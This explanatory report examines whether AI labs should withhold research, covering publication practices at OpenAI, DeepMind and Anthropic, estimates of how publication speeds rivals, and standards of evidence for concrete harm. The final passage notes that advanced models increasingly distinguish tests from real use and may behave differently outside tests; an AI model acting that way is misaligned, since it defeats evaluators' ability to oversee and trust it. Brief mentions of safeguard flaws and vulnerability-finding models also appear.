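# Should AI labs stop publishing research, and what evidence of harm would justify withholding it?

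## What do AI labs publish, what do they hold back, and why?

AI labs are the companies and research groups that develop artificial intelligence systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Their scientists find better ways to train models, measure what models can do, and discover flaws that let users get around safeguards. University scientists normally publish such findings, but a lab decides case by case whether to publish a finding in full, publish part of it, delay publication, show it to selected people or keep it to itself.

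The leading labs published much of their work in the 2010s and have since become more selective. Two safety arguments bear on whether they should hold back more. The first is that publication speeds up AI development in general and so leaves less time for safety work, which this report calls acceleration harm. The second concerns concrete harm, meaning injury, loss or exposure suffered by identifiable people or systems through a route that someone can describe and test. Labs also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety, and these are the reasons insiders give in the best-documented cases.

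### What a lab can withhold

A lab can keep the existence of a result secret. It can also announce the result, with performance figures, but hold back the method. For example, a company may claim that its model has proved a theorem without publishing the proof. Or it can describe the method in a paper but hold back the training data, the code or the weights, which are the numbers a model ends up with after training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and modify it.

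What outsiders can do with a lab's published research depends on which parts the lab withholds. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier replication study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, but it is plausible that sharing code helps, since code often contains details that the text of a paper omits. Releasing weights raises a different problem, because a lab cannot recall them once people have downloaded copies.

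Between full publication and silence lie several intermediate options.

| Option | What the public gets | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The paper, with data, code and weights where they exist | Nothing remains |
| Embargo | Everything, after a delay | The lab keeps it until the date |
| Redaction | The paper without certain passages, figures or files | The lab keeps them, often for good |
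| Staged release | A smaller or weaker version, then more | The lab checks for misuse between steps |
| Managed access | A summary, or nothing | Vetted people receive the sensitive material under conditions |
| Coordinated disclosure | The weakness, usually after a deadline | Those who can fix it hear of it first |
| Silence | Nothing | The lab keeps the finding |

Labs combine embargoes, coordinated disclosure and staged releases, which end in different ways. An embargo ends on a set date, whatever has happened in the meantime. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker of a faulty product time to repair it. A staged release, such as OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, moves forward only if the lab is satisfied with the previous step.

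### Reasons for publishing and for withholding

Labs publish partly because the people they want to hire expect it. A scientist's next job depends on papers, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* quotes an anonymous DeepMind source who told the Financial Times that a bar on publishing is "a career killer". Labs also share in the credit for the work their scientists publish. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

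Publication also lets outsiders check the work and build on it. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who spent seven years at Google, thinks research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He argued to his colleagues that the field has much to learn in little time and that no single organisation will work everything out (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*).

Influence is another reason to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any one of the universities. A lab can expect some say in later standards if other people adopt its tests and definitions.

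The plainest motive for withholding research is commercial advantage. A rival who reads how a model works can copy it without paying for the failed experiments. Companies also have their reputations to protect, since some findings embarrass them or invite lawsuits and regulation. Strauss and colleagues argue that the firms best placed to observe how AI products behave in use have economic and reputational reasons to play down the problems they see. Their figures only loosely support this argument. High-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use were the subject of 4% of the companies' papers, but of only 6% of papers from universities, which have no such products to protect.

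The remaining reasons to withhold research are acceleration harm and concrete harm. A lab trying to slow the field down would hold back methods that make models more capable but keep publishing safety research. A lab trying to prevent a concrete harm would remove the dangerous detail, warn whoever could fix the weakness, and publish the rest. A lab protecting its sales would also hide its methods, but it could publish them once rivals had caught up. A lab worried about its reputation would suppress a poor test score even if publishing it could endanger nobody. What a lab withholds, and for how long, is therefore evidence of its motive, and sometimes better evidence than its own explanation.

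### From the transformer to the six-month embargo

In 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, a neural network design that now underlies most large language models, including OpenAI's. Sherwood News notes that Google was slow to profit from it. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a DeepMind researcher has since doubted that the company would publish such a paper today.

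OpenAI began with a stronger commitment to openness than Google's. Elon Musk, one of its founders, has said that he chose the name because he wanted the lab to publish all its research. By 2018 the lab was preparing to do less. In the charter that it issued that year, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in future. It expected the sharing of safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter also contains an early form of the acceleration argument, a worry about a late-stage race to build highly autonomous AI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It gives no commercial reason for publishing less. (OpenAI issued new principles in 2026; Index.vn, comparing the two texts, finds much less in the later one about artificial general intelligence, the highly autonomous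 AI that the charter was about.)

The expected reduction in publishing came with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, how the dataset was constructed and the training method. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model, based on a design Google had published six years earlier. OpenAI justified the omissions by citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of transparency.

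The GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked them in an interview that appeared the same week. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported him saying that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. Sutskever said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. Safety may still have been a real reason in 2023, but his answer means that OpenAI would probably have withheld the same details without it, so the report is poor evidence that OpenAI had identified a danger in publishing them.

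Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023, and ITdaily says the company's new approach to publication began with that merger. Carlini, who had come from Brain, wrote in March 2025 that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", and he left for Anthropic.

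A month later the Financial Times described the rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists reported stricter vetting, more bureaucracy and an embargo of up to six months on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Some papers were never published. According to ITdaily's summary, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. Sherwood News relays the claim that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. ITdaily says DeepMind did not want to appear hostile.

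This last claim bears most directly on safety. If DeepMind told OpenAI about the weaknesses privately, OpenAI could fix them and the public lost little. If it told nobody, users remained exposed to anyone else who found them.

DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. It also said it still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged a change of policy.

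The many outlets that carried the story were repeating one investigation based on anonymous sources, so their reports count as a single piece of evidence. Carlini's account is independent, first-hand and earlier, and it supports the general claim that approval became harder to get. It does not confirm the embargo or the blocked papers, because he chose not to publish the details of his complaints. If the story's details are right, the motives are fairly clear. A delay of some months protects a commercial lead and suppressing unflattering comparisons protects a reputation, and neither has an obvious connection with danger to anyone.

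Critics expected a broad loss to science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under its new rules. Her concern goes further than the reported embargo, which covered commercially valuable generative AI and not scientific tools in general.

### Have the rules driven researchers away?

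Labs published partly to recruit, so a lab that tightens its publication rules ought to lose some staff. Figures released in August 2026 by the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, seem to support this. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's share of the hires Zeki recorded for these jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that the decline coincided with DeepMind tightening its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

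The timing does not show that the rules caused the departures, because too much else happened over the same period. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration over Google's standing against its competitors. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab ended up building products. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported on delayed models and a dispute with staff over defence contracts.

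The leavers' destinations do not show why they left, either. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far fewer papers than DeepMind, so they would be an odd choice for people whose main grievance was that they could not publish. But Carlini moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for that reason, after satisfying himself that Anthropic would let him publish security research. Separating the causes would require comparing researchers whose papers DeepMind had delayed or blocked with similar colleagues whose papers went through. Zeki's data record jobs and employers, so they do not allow that comparison.

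### What the labs publish now

Strauss and colleagues offer the most useful count by company. They gathered papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided credit for each among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, Google DeepMind produced 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. The gap is real, but the totals aren't directly comparable, because DeepMind is an older lab inside a much larger company and the counts for OpenAI and Anthropic include research blog posts. Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind.

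OpenAI now addresses the public mainly through its website. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) assembled a corpus of OpenAI's output from 2015 to 2025 that contained 424 web articles and 180 machine-readable publications. According to Carlini, Anthropic decides what to publish by subject. He wrote that the company does not regard training models and designing products as research and does not publish that work, but does publish safety research because it believes safety should not be a competitive advantage. Carlini was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and he acknowledged that it might not reassure everyone as it had reassured him. Anthropic has also used managed access for its most capable models. Sherwood News reported that the company restricted the full version of its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

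Google still publishes many papers despite the embargo. It had more than 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). That is a little over 3% of the 5,286 papers that *Whose Safety?* (2026) records for the conference in 2025. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) reports more than 130 for the ICML conference in July 2026. Both figures cover the whole company, not only DeepMind, and neither shows which papers the company delayed or stopped.

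Meta and DeepSeek have gone further than these labs by releasing models with open weights, but companies that release weights are not necessarily open about anything else. Fortune (2025) reported that critics found the safety report for Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, short and thin on detail, and that Google and OpenAI were late with the safety documents for new models. Strauss and colleagues probably undercount Meta because they did not search its website, and they left out Chinese companies. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks Alibaba and Tencent among the most prolific industrial partners of universities, but it counts joint papers, which are weak evidence of what either company holds back.

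Coakley and colleagues examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share with at least one industry author had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The number of papers at these conferences grew tenfold from 2014 to 2024, so a smaller share does not mean that companies published fewer papers. Secrecy is only one possible cause of the decline. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that cost-cutting and posting papers online without presenting them at a conference may explain a similar fall in industry-funded papers after 2020.

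One of Coakley and colleagues' results suggests that companies are selective about what they publish. Since 2018, industry papers have documented their methods, code and data more fully than academic papers on most of the measures the team compared. The team tentatively explains this by suggesting that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, so they can share its details freely.

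Hassabis confirmed the commercial motive in January 2026, when he told Semafor that commercial pressure meant labs could not share some things as openly as before, which was "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". In the same interview, reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he said that it might be good if AI advanced more slowly. The article lists the retreat from open research among the things slowing it down. On that view, secrecy that companies adopted for profit is already causing some of the delay that proponents of the acceleration argument want. Staff at other leading labs have told Albergotti that secrecy causes no delay, because researchers change employers so often that their work might as well be public.

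## Does publishing speed up AI progress enough to justify withholding?

The staff who spoke to Albergotti believe that secrecy doesn't delay AI progress. If so, withholding research to gain time is pointless, however dangerous AI may be. But if the staff are wrong, every paper on how to train a better model speeds up progress, and a lab that worries about AI has a reason not to publish such papers.

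The acceleration argument has four steps. A lab publishes a method and its rivals learn from it. The rivals then reach some level of capability sooner. This leaves society less time to prepare, whether by learning to control such systems, writing laws or strengthening its defences. That makes a disaster more likely. All four steps have to hold, so the harm is small if any one is weak. Labs do read each other's papers, so the dispute is over how much sooner they advance as a result and how much the lost time matters.

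Publication may also do harm by allowing more labs to compete and narrowing the gaps between them. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues imagine 20 major labs, all within three months of the leader. A lab that stopped to run a safety test could lose its place, so it would feel pressure to skip the test. Publication also helps reckless groups as much as careful ones, and even if nine groups in ten are cautious, the tenth is still the most likely to build and release something dangerous.

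Wasil and colleagues concede that withholding would probably have little effect on when very powerful AI arrives. Their argument still holds, because a race can become more dangerous without ending any sooner. But they acknowledge that it depends on the leading labs behaving more responsibly than those chasing them. Otherwise, secrecy protects the lead of labs that are no more responsible than their rivals.

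They add that publishing, unlike withholding, can't be undone. This is a reason to wait when the stakes are unclear, but it applies equally to every paper, so it doesn't help a lab choose which ones to withhold.

### From withholding methods to withholding everything

Anthropic applied the argument to capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) separates this from alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. The company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was also cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

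Keeping training methods from competitors is also good business, so that part of the policy is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Holding Claude back is better evidence, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Anthropic's categories are harder to apply than they look. The company notes that safety researchers often debate whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was safety research. The technique made models better behaved and more valuable to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research, but a lab with the same policy that counted it as capabilities research would have kept it secret.

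The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, went further, although it had no product to protect. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the worry about capabilities. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so anyone who discovers it can safely publish it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. MIRI could not tell which of the two its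 own ideas would resemble, since the consequences of a deep insight may take five or ten years to appear. It therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

This worry was only one of MIRI's reasons. Researchers had reported that they avoided whole lines of thought when they feared where the ideas might lead, and that they thought more freely in retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, despite making it harder to recruit, raise money, collaborate and get outside criticism. These are MIRI's impressions of its own work, with no comparison group. Soares also observed that the worry about capabilities matters less if very powerful AI is close, because theoretical ideas would then have no time to influence how people build it. But the worry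 matters more in that case for a method that a rival could use next month.

Leake (2024), in *Please Stop Publishing Ideas/Insights/Research About AI*, extended the argument to almost the entire field. Building a safe superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and far more people, with far more money, are trying to do the latter. A published idea therefore reaches more people who will use it to build AI than people who will use it to make AI safe. Leake thinks publishing an idea almost never helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. On this view, even a small push in the wrong direction is harmful, and discussing an idea that is already public can be too, because drawing attention to it can help someone use it.

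Comparing the two effects is sensible, but counting the readers on each side is not enough, because some readers gain more than others. A large lab with thousands of engineers may learn nothing from a paper that saves an isolated safety researcher a year.

### What safety research loses

Some people who take the danger just as seriously think that withholding information makes it worse. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had supported the creation of ARC Evals, a team that tested what language models could do. In *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities* (2023), he argued that the team should share its tasks, results and observations about the models' strengths and weaknesses, even where these contained small hints for improving the models.

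Christiano's main reason for sharing information about what models can do is that people prepare badly for systems they underestimate. A lab that thinks its model is weak will not guard it properly, and governments respond mostly to abilities they can see. He guesses that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. The people pushing hardest for progress already use the models every day, so they learn little from test results, while outsiders learn a great deal. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing this information are five to ten times the harm from the acceleration it causes.

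Christiano also doubts that speeding up AI by a day now loses the world a full day overall. Improvements that nobody makes today remain available, and developers will make them quickly once they have more money. Making them now leaves fewer for later. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day today, by improving systems that use language models to carry out tasks, slows it by about half a day later. He also thinks a later day is worth about twice as much, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and politicians will be more attentive. On those figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now.

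The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Christiano is sympathetic to estimates of the time regained that range from zero to 0.9 of a day. Acceleration is a pure loss at zero but clearly a gain at 0.9, if later days are still worth double. He says he would hesitate to speed up AI deliberately based on this reasoning. His case for sharing also doesn't cover methods that make training cheaper, which is the kind of work Anthropic keeps to itself.

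The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that silence damages safety research. Alignment researchers who hide their work from the people building powerful systems cannot influence how those systems are built. Researchers who avoid any topic with implications for capabilities will also avoid the most promising ones, because making a general intelligence safe involves learning how it works. The essay quotes a person who had followed MIRI's policy and came to think it "overly cautious". The fear had been that MIRI's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work, but this person concluded that there had been too little evidence for that fear.

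The essay doesn't estimate how much withholding research would delay AI progress, and leaves readers to decide whether the delay is worth what is lost by not publishing. One commenter defended withholding only certain ideas, namely those that, if correct, anyone building very powerful AI will have to discover. A safety researcher can keep such an idea private, continue thinking about it, and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. This does little harm if the safety work that depends on the idea can wait, but a lot if that work needs years of effort from many people.

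### What the publication of GPT-3 sped up

The most detailed evidence on how much time is lost when labs publish concerns GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, Cottier (2022) traced how the ability to build such models spread. He spent roughly 500 hours studying nine models, including GPT-3, for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He used public sources and consulted about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had experience with large language models.

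DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper appeared, although it published nothing about Gopher for another year. Meta completed the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, a model called OPT-175B, after 23 months. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but had not fully grasped how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Once they learned this from GPT-3, they built their own. For most other developers, Cottier says, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by the shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size.

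His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He also estimates the counterfactual delay, which is how much later others would have reached the same result without the publication. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research that led to it, he estimates that another developer would have found one or the other about six months later, with the same interval.

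A companion post, Cottier's *Drivers of Large Language Model Diffusion* (2022), shows how uncertain these estimates are. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had already begun building larger language models and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether that push came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement that followed. The excitement surged only after the paper was out, when people with access to the model began posting examples of its work on Twitter. A lab that withholds a paper but lets customers use the model may therefore still reveal that the approach works, which is the most valuable fact.

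Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. This is a weighted average of three very different figures. The general trend in computing power implied that GPT-3 was about 25 months early, while an adjusted trend that allowed for unusually large models implied two months. The third figure, 12 months, came from one researcher's passing remark. Cottier thinks the most likely explanation for the early arrival is that OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing power than anyone else.

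The details of how to build GPT-3 mattered less to the leading labs. *Publication Decisions for Large Language Models*, another part of the study, estimates the value of several of these details. Some of the estimates are hypothetical because OpenAI never released GPT-3's training code.

| What a lab publishes | Who gains | Estimated saving (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that GPT-3 exists and works well | DeepMind and Google | 6 months (1 to 18 months) |
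| Training code | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | 2 months (1 to 6 months) |
| Training code | Meta | 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| A large training dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training | Anyone copying the model | 8% of the computing cost (1% to 20%) |
| Weights | People adapting models to particular tasks | Half a month (0 to 2 months) |

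Cottier is 90% confident that training code published a year or more late saves leading developers no more than a month. Weights released two years after GPT-3 did little to help these developers build more advanced models, because they had already built better ones.

Small releases can add up, however. OpenAI did not explain the software it had used to train GPT-3, and engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia spent time developing their own. Nvidia published its code, Meta used it for OPT-175B, and several other groups used it too. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Each published tool makes the next model easier to build, even when nobody publishes the model, so valuing each item separately in a table probably understates their combined value.

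All of these numbers are one researcher's judgement. Cottier warns that his estimates often span a factor of ten, that his cases come from one narrow area and that many of his conclusions rest more on logic and intuition than on evidence. The study puts the time that GPT-3's published hyperparameters saved EleutherAI at two weeks in one part and a month in another. Cottier also thought more secrecy would be good overall, which makes it notable that he found so little effect on the leading labs from code and weights, the things people usually argue about.

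His main finding is in tension with Christiano's case for openness. What spurred DeepMind and Google was news of what a model could do, the kind of information Christiano wants people to share. The difference in dates can reconcile the two. In 2020 many researchers doubted that simply making models bigger would work. By 2023, when Christiano was writing, companies were already investing billions of dollars in making them bigger, and another good test score would have changed few minds. If so, evidence of what a model can do speeds up rivals mostly when it surprises them.

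### What happened when OpenAI withheld its method

OpenAI withheld much more when it announced o1 in September 2024. o1 was an early reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI published its test scores and reported that it did better with more time to think and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that earn a reward. The company did not publish the training recipe. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

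DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model about ten weeks after the o1 announcement. In January 2025, just over four months after the announcement, it published the weights of its R1 model and a paper describing how it had trained the model. R1 performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The same day DeepSeek published R1, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a reasoning model trained in a broadly similar way.

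Withholding the recipe thus gave OpenAI a lead of roughly four months over its best-placed rivals. The lead might have been longer if OpenAI had announced nothing, because the announcement revealed that the approach worked and roughly what it involved. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, some of the knowledge may have leaked through the product. But two companies arrived at similar methods at the same time, which suggests that others were close behind anyway.

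R1's publication then helped a different group. Within weeks, university researchers and small companies were using DeepSeek's paper to reproduce parts of the method in much smaller models. This fits Cottier's finding for GPT-3 that strong competitors need only learn that something works, while weaker ones need the details of the method. A detailed paper therefore has little effect on when the leading labs reach a given level of capability, and more on how many others can follow them. That makes it a bigger concern for Wasil and colleagues, who worry about races with many competitors, than for anyone who worries mainly about how soon the leading labs reach that level.

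A broader measure gives a similar delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. That lag reflects all the closed labs' secrets as well as their advantages in money and computing power, so withholding one method is unlikely to delay open-weight developers much longer. But many developers still publish, and companies that release open weights learn from their papers, so the gap might widen if publication stopped. Rivals may also have caught up without ever discovering some withheld methods, which an average lag would not show.

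### How many months is one method worth?

Suppose a lab finds a method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, so that a model of a given quality needs only two-thirds of the computing power. A rival who reads about the method makes that gain at once. To express it as time, one asks how long the field would have taken to improve by the same factor. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the answer is

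ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years,

or about 4.4 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the same method is worth ln 1.5 / ln 6, or about 2.7 months. A single method is worth less time in a field that moves faster.

Nobody knows the growth rate precisely. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That means efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that range, the method would be equal to three to eight months of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, at which the method would be equal to three and a half months.

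If efficiency triples each year, fewer than three methods that each bring a 1.5-fold gain would account for a year's progress in the field. A few papers contribute more. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of data they used. Cottier estimates that following their advice cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about three, which is about a year of progress at the same rate. A more typical paper that improves efficiency by 1% contributes about three days of progress.

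These figures give the size of the head start, which lasts until the rival would have found the method by itself. If finding the 1.5-fold method would have taken three months, publication puts the rival 4.4 months ahead of where it would have been, but only for those three months. In this simple picture, publication brings forward only the milestones that the rival reaches during that time, and by no more than three months.

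This simple picture could understate the harm from publishing in two ways. First, researchers build on what they read. If the next discovery depends on this one, it may also come up to three months early, and so may the discovery after that, in which case the head start would last indefinitely. Second, small gains accumulate. A hundred papers that each improve efficiency by 1% would, if all the gains combined, be worth almost 11 months of progress. A lab setting a policy for all its papers might therefore have reason to withhold them, even though no single author would have much reason to hold back.

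Other omissions make the estimated speedup from publishing too high. Labs also advance by buying more computing power. If computing power also triples each year, the combined growth is ninefold, and the method with the 1.5-fold gain is worth only 2.2 months of progress. Not all published gains transfer to other labs, either. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company's hardware differs somewhat and that a lab has to design its training around its own.

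AI systems that carry out research would both strengthen and weaken the case for withholding. Rivals could put a published method to use faster, but they could also find an unpublished one sooner by themselves, so withholding it would delay them less. Mathematicians may already be seeing something like this. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. If AI research goes the same way, announcing a result while hiding the method will help rivals almost as much as publishing it, and only complete silence will delay them. Tao feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions and that their field would suffer.

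### A harm with no victim and no threshold

The main objection to the acceleration argument is that it could justify withholding almost anything. The harm has no identifiable victim, and there is no threshold for how much a paper can speed up AI before it should be withheld. No test could show afterwards whether a particular paper had brought a disaster closer, so people who use the argument don't risk being proved wrong.

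People who accept the argument tend to widen it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* collects examples of writers concerned about AI risk advising against working on capabilities, then against publishing some research on how models work internally, then against funding AI companies or building applications on existing models. Leake rejects the idea of a minimum size outright. Christiano remarks that the causes blamed in the most extreme worries about acceleration add up to far more than 100% of the variation in the pace of progress. The argument is also convenient for companies, which would hide their best training methods for profit anyway.

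The harm from speeding up AI progress could still be real even if no victim can be identified. Exhaust from all cars shortens lives, and governments limit it without tracing any death to a particular driver, because they can measure emissions and have good evidence of what the total does to people's lungs. The acceleration argument has only a rough equivalent of the emissions measurements, in the months of head start and the counterfactual delay. It has no comparable evidence of harm, because nobody has measured how much an extra month of preparation would reduce the chance of a disaster.

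A month may also become more valuable. In 2023 Anthropic warned that using advanced AI to do AI research could create feedback loops and make the transition to very powerful systems especially swift. A method for automating research would raise the speed of progress as well as the level, unlike the efficiency gain in the worked example. Suppose it doubled a rival's growth in efficiency from threefold to sixfold a year. The rival would then make nearly 20 months of progress at the old pace every 12 months. If the rival would have found the ordinary efficiency gain itself after three months, its head start would disappear by then. With the automation method, and the same three months, it would keep the extra progress and remain more than a month ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A lab that fears acceleration therefore has a stronger reason to withhold a method for automating research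 than a method for cheaper training, even if its rivals are equally close to finding both.

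## What evidence of harm to people would justify withholding?

Supporters of the concrete-harm position would have labs publish by default and withhold a paper only when it poses a clear and actual danger to people. They want somebody to be able to describe who would misuse the result, what they would do with it and who would suffer. Other people can then check the claim and may find that it is wrong. A lab that withholds a paper because of acceleration harm does not meet this standard, because it cannot name anyone the paper would hurt.

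### Who holds this position?

The most careful account of when publishing should stop being the default concerns open weights, though Carlini's case for open security research comes close. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask "what additional risk is society subject to because of open foundation models", compared with closed models and older technology. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper's 25 contributors include Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, Joelle Pineau of Meta, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They wrote in their own names, not on behalf of their employers.

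On this view, a model that repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia adds no danger, however alarming the subject. But Kapoor and colleagues find considerable added danger in one area, sexual images of real people made without their consent. They point to incidents involving open models that led to "clear, demonstrated harm".

The position puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold. Governments have often done the reverse with nuclear weapons research, treating it as "born secret", so that it stays classified unless a formal review clears it. MIRI's policy also made secrecy the default. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* discusses the nuclear precedent and concludes that simply restricting publication is undesirable because openness has too many benefits.

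Some supporters of open publication also worry that if one prominent lab makes secrecy look acceptable, others may follow. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that an open research culture gives companies a social reason to publish.

People inside the labs have disagreed from early on about how much proof of harm to require. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who accepted that selective openness would set research back but thought it worthwhile. He said refusing to slow down was like "saying scientific progress is more important than societal stability". Clark and the EFF both wanted to avoid harm to people, but they disagreed about how strong the evidence of harm had to be before a lab gave up the benefits of publishing.

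### From a conceivable misuse to a documented victim

Suppose a lab develops a method that helps a language model find flaws in the software hospitals use to store patient records. The evidence that publishing the method would hurt someone could have any of five levels of strength.

The weakest evidence is a conceivable misuse, such as the possibility that criminals could use a method to steal records. Researchers can test this possibility, but it does not establish that the method works on real software or that criminals lack an easier way in. Almost any useful result has a conceivable misuse, so a lab that withheld research on this evidence alone would publish very little.

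A laboratory demonstration is stronger evidence. If a model breaks into a lab's copy of a hospital's system, the misuse is possible, at least under the conditions the researchers chose. But they may have left out defences that real hospitals have, or helped the model past difficulties that would stop a thief. A failed demonstration can also mislead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

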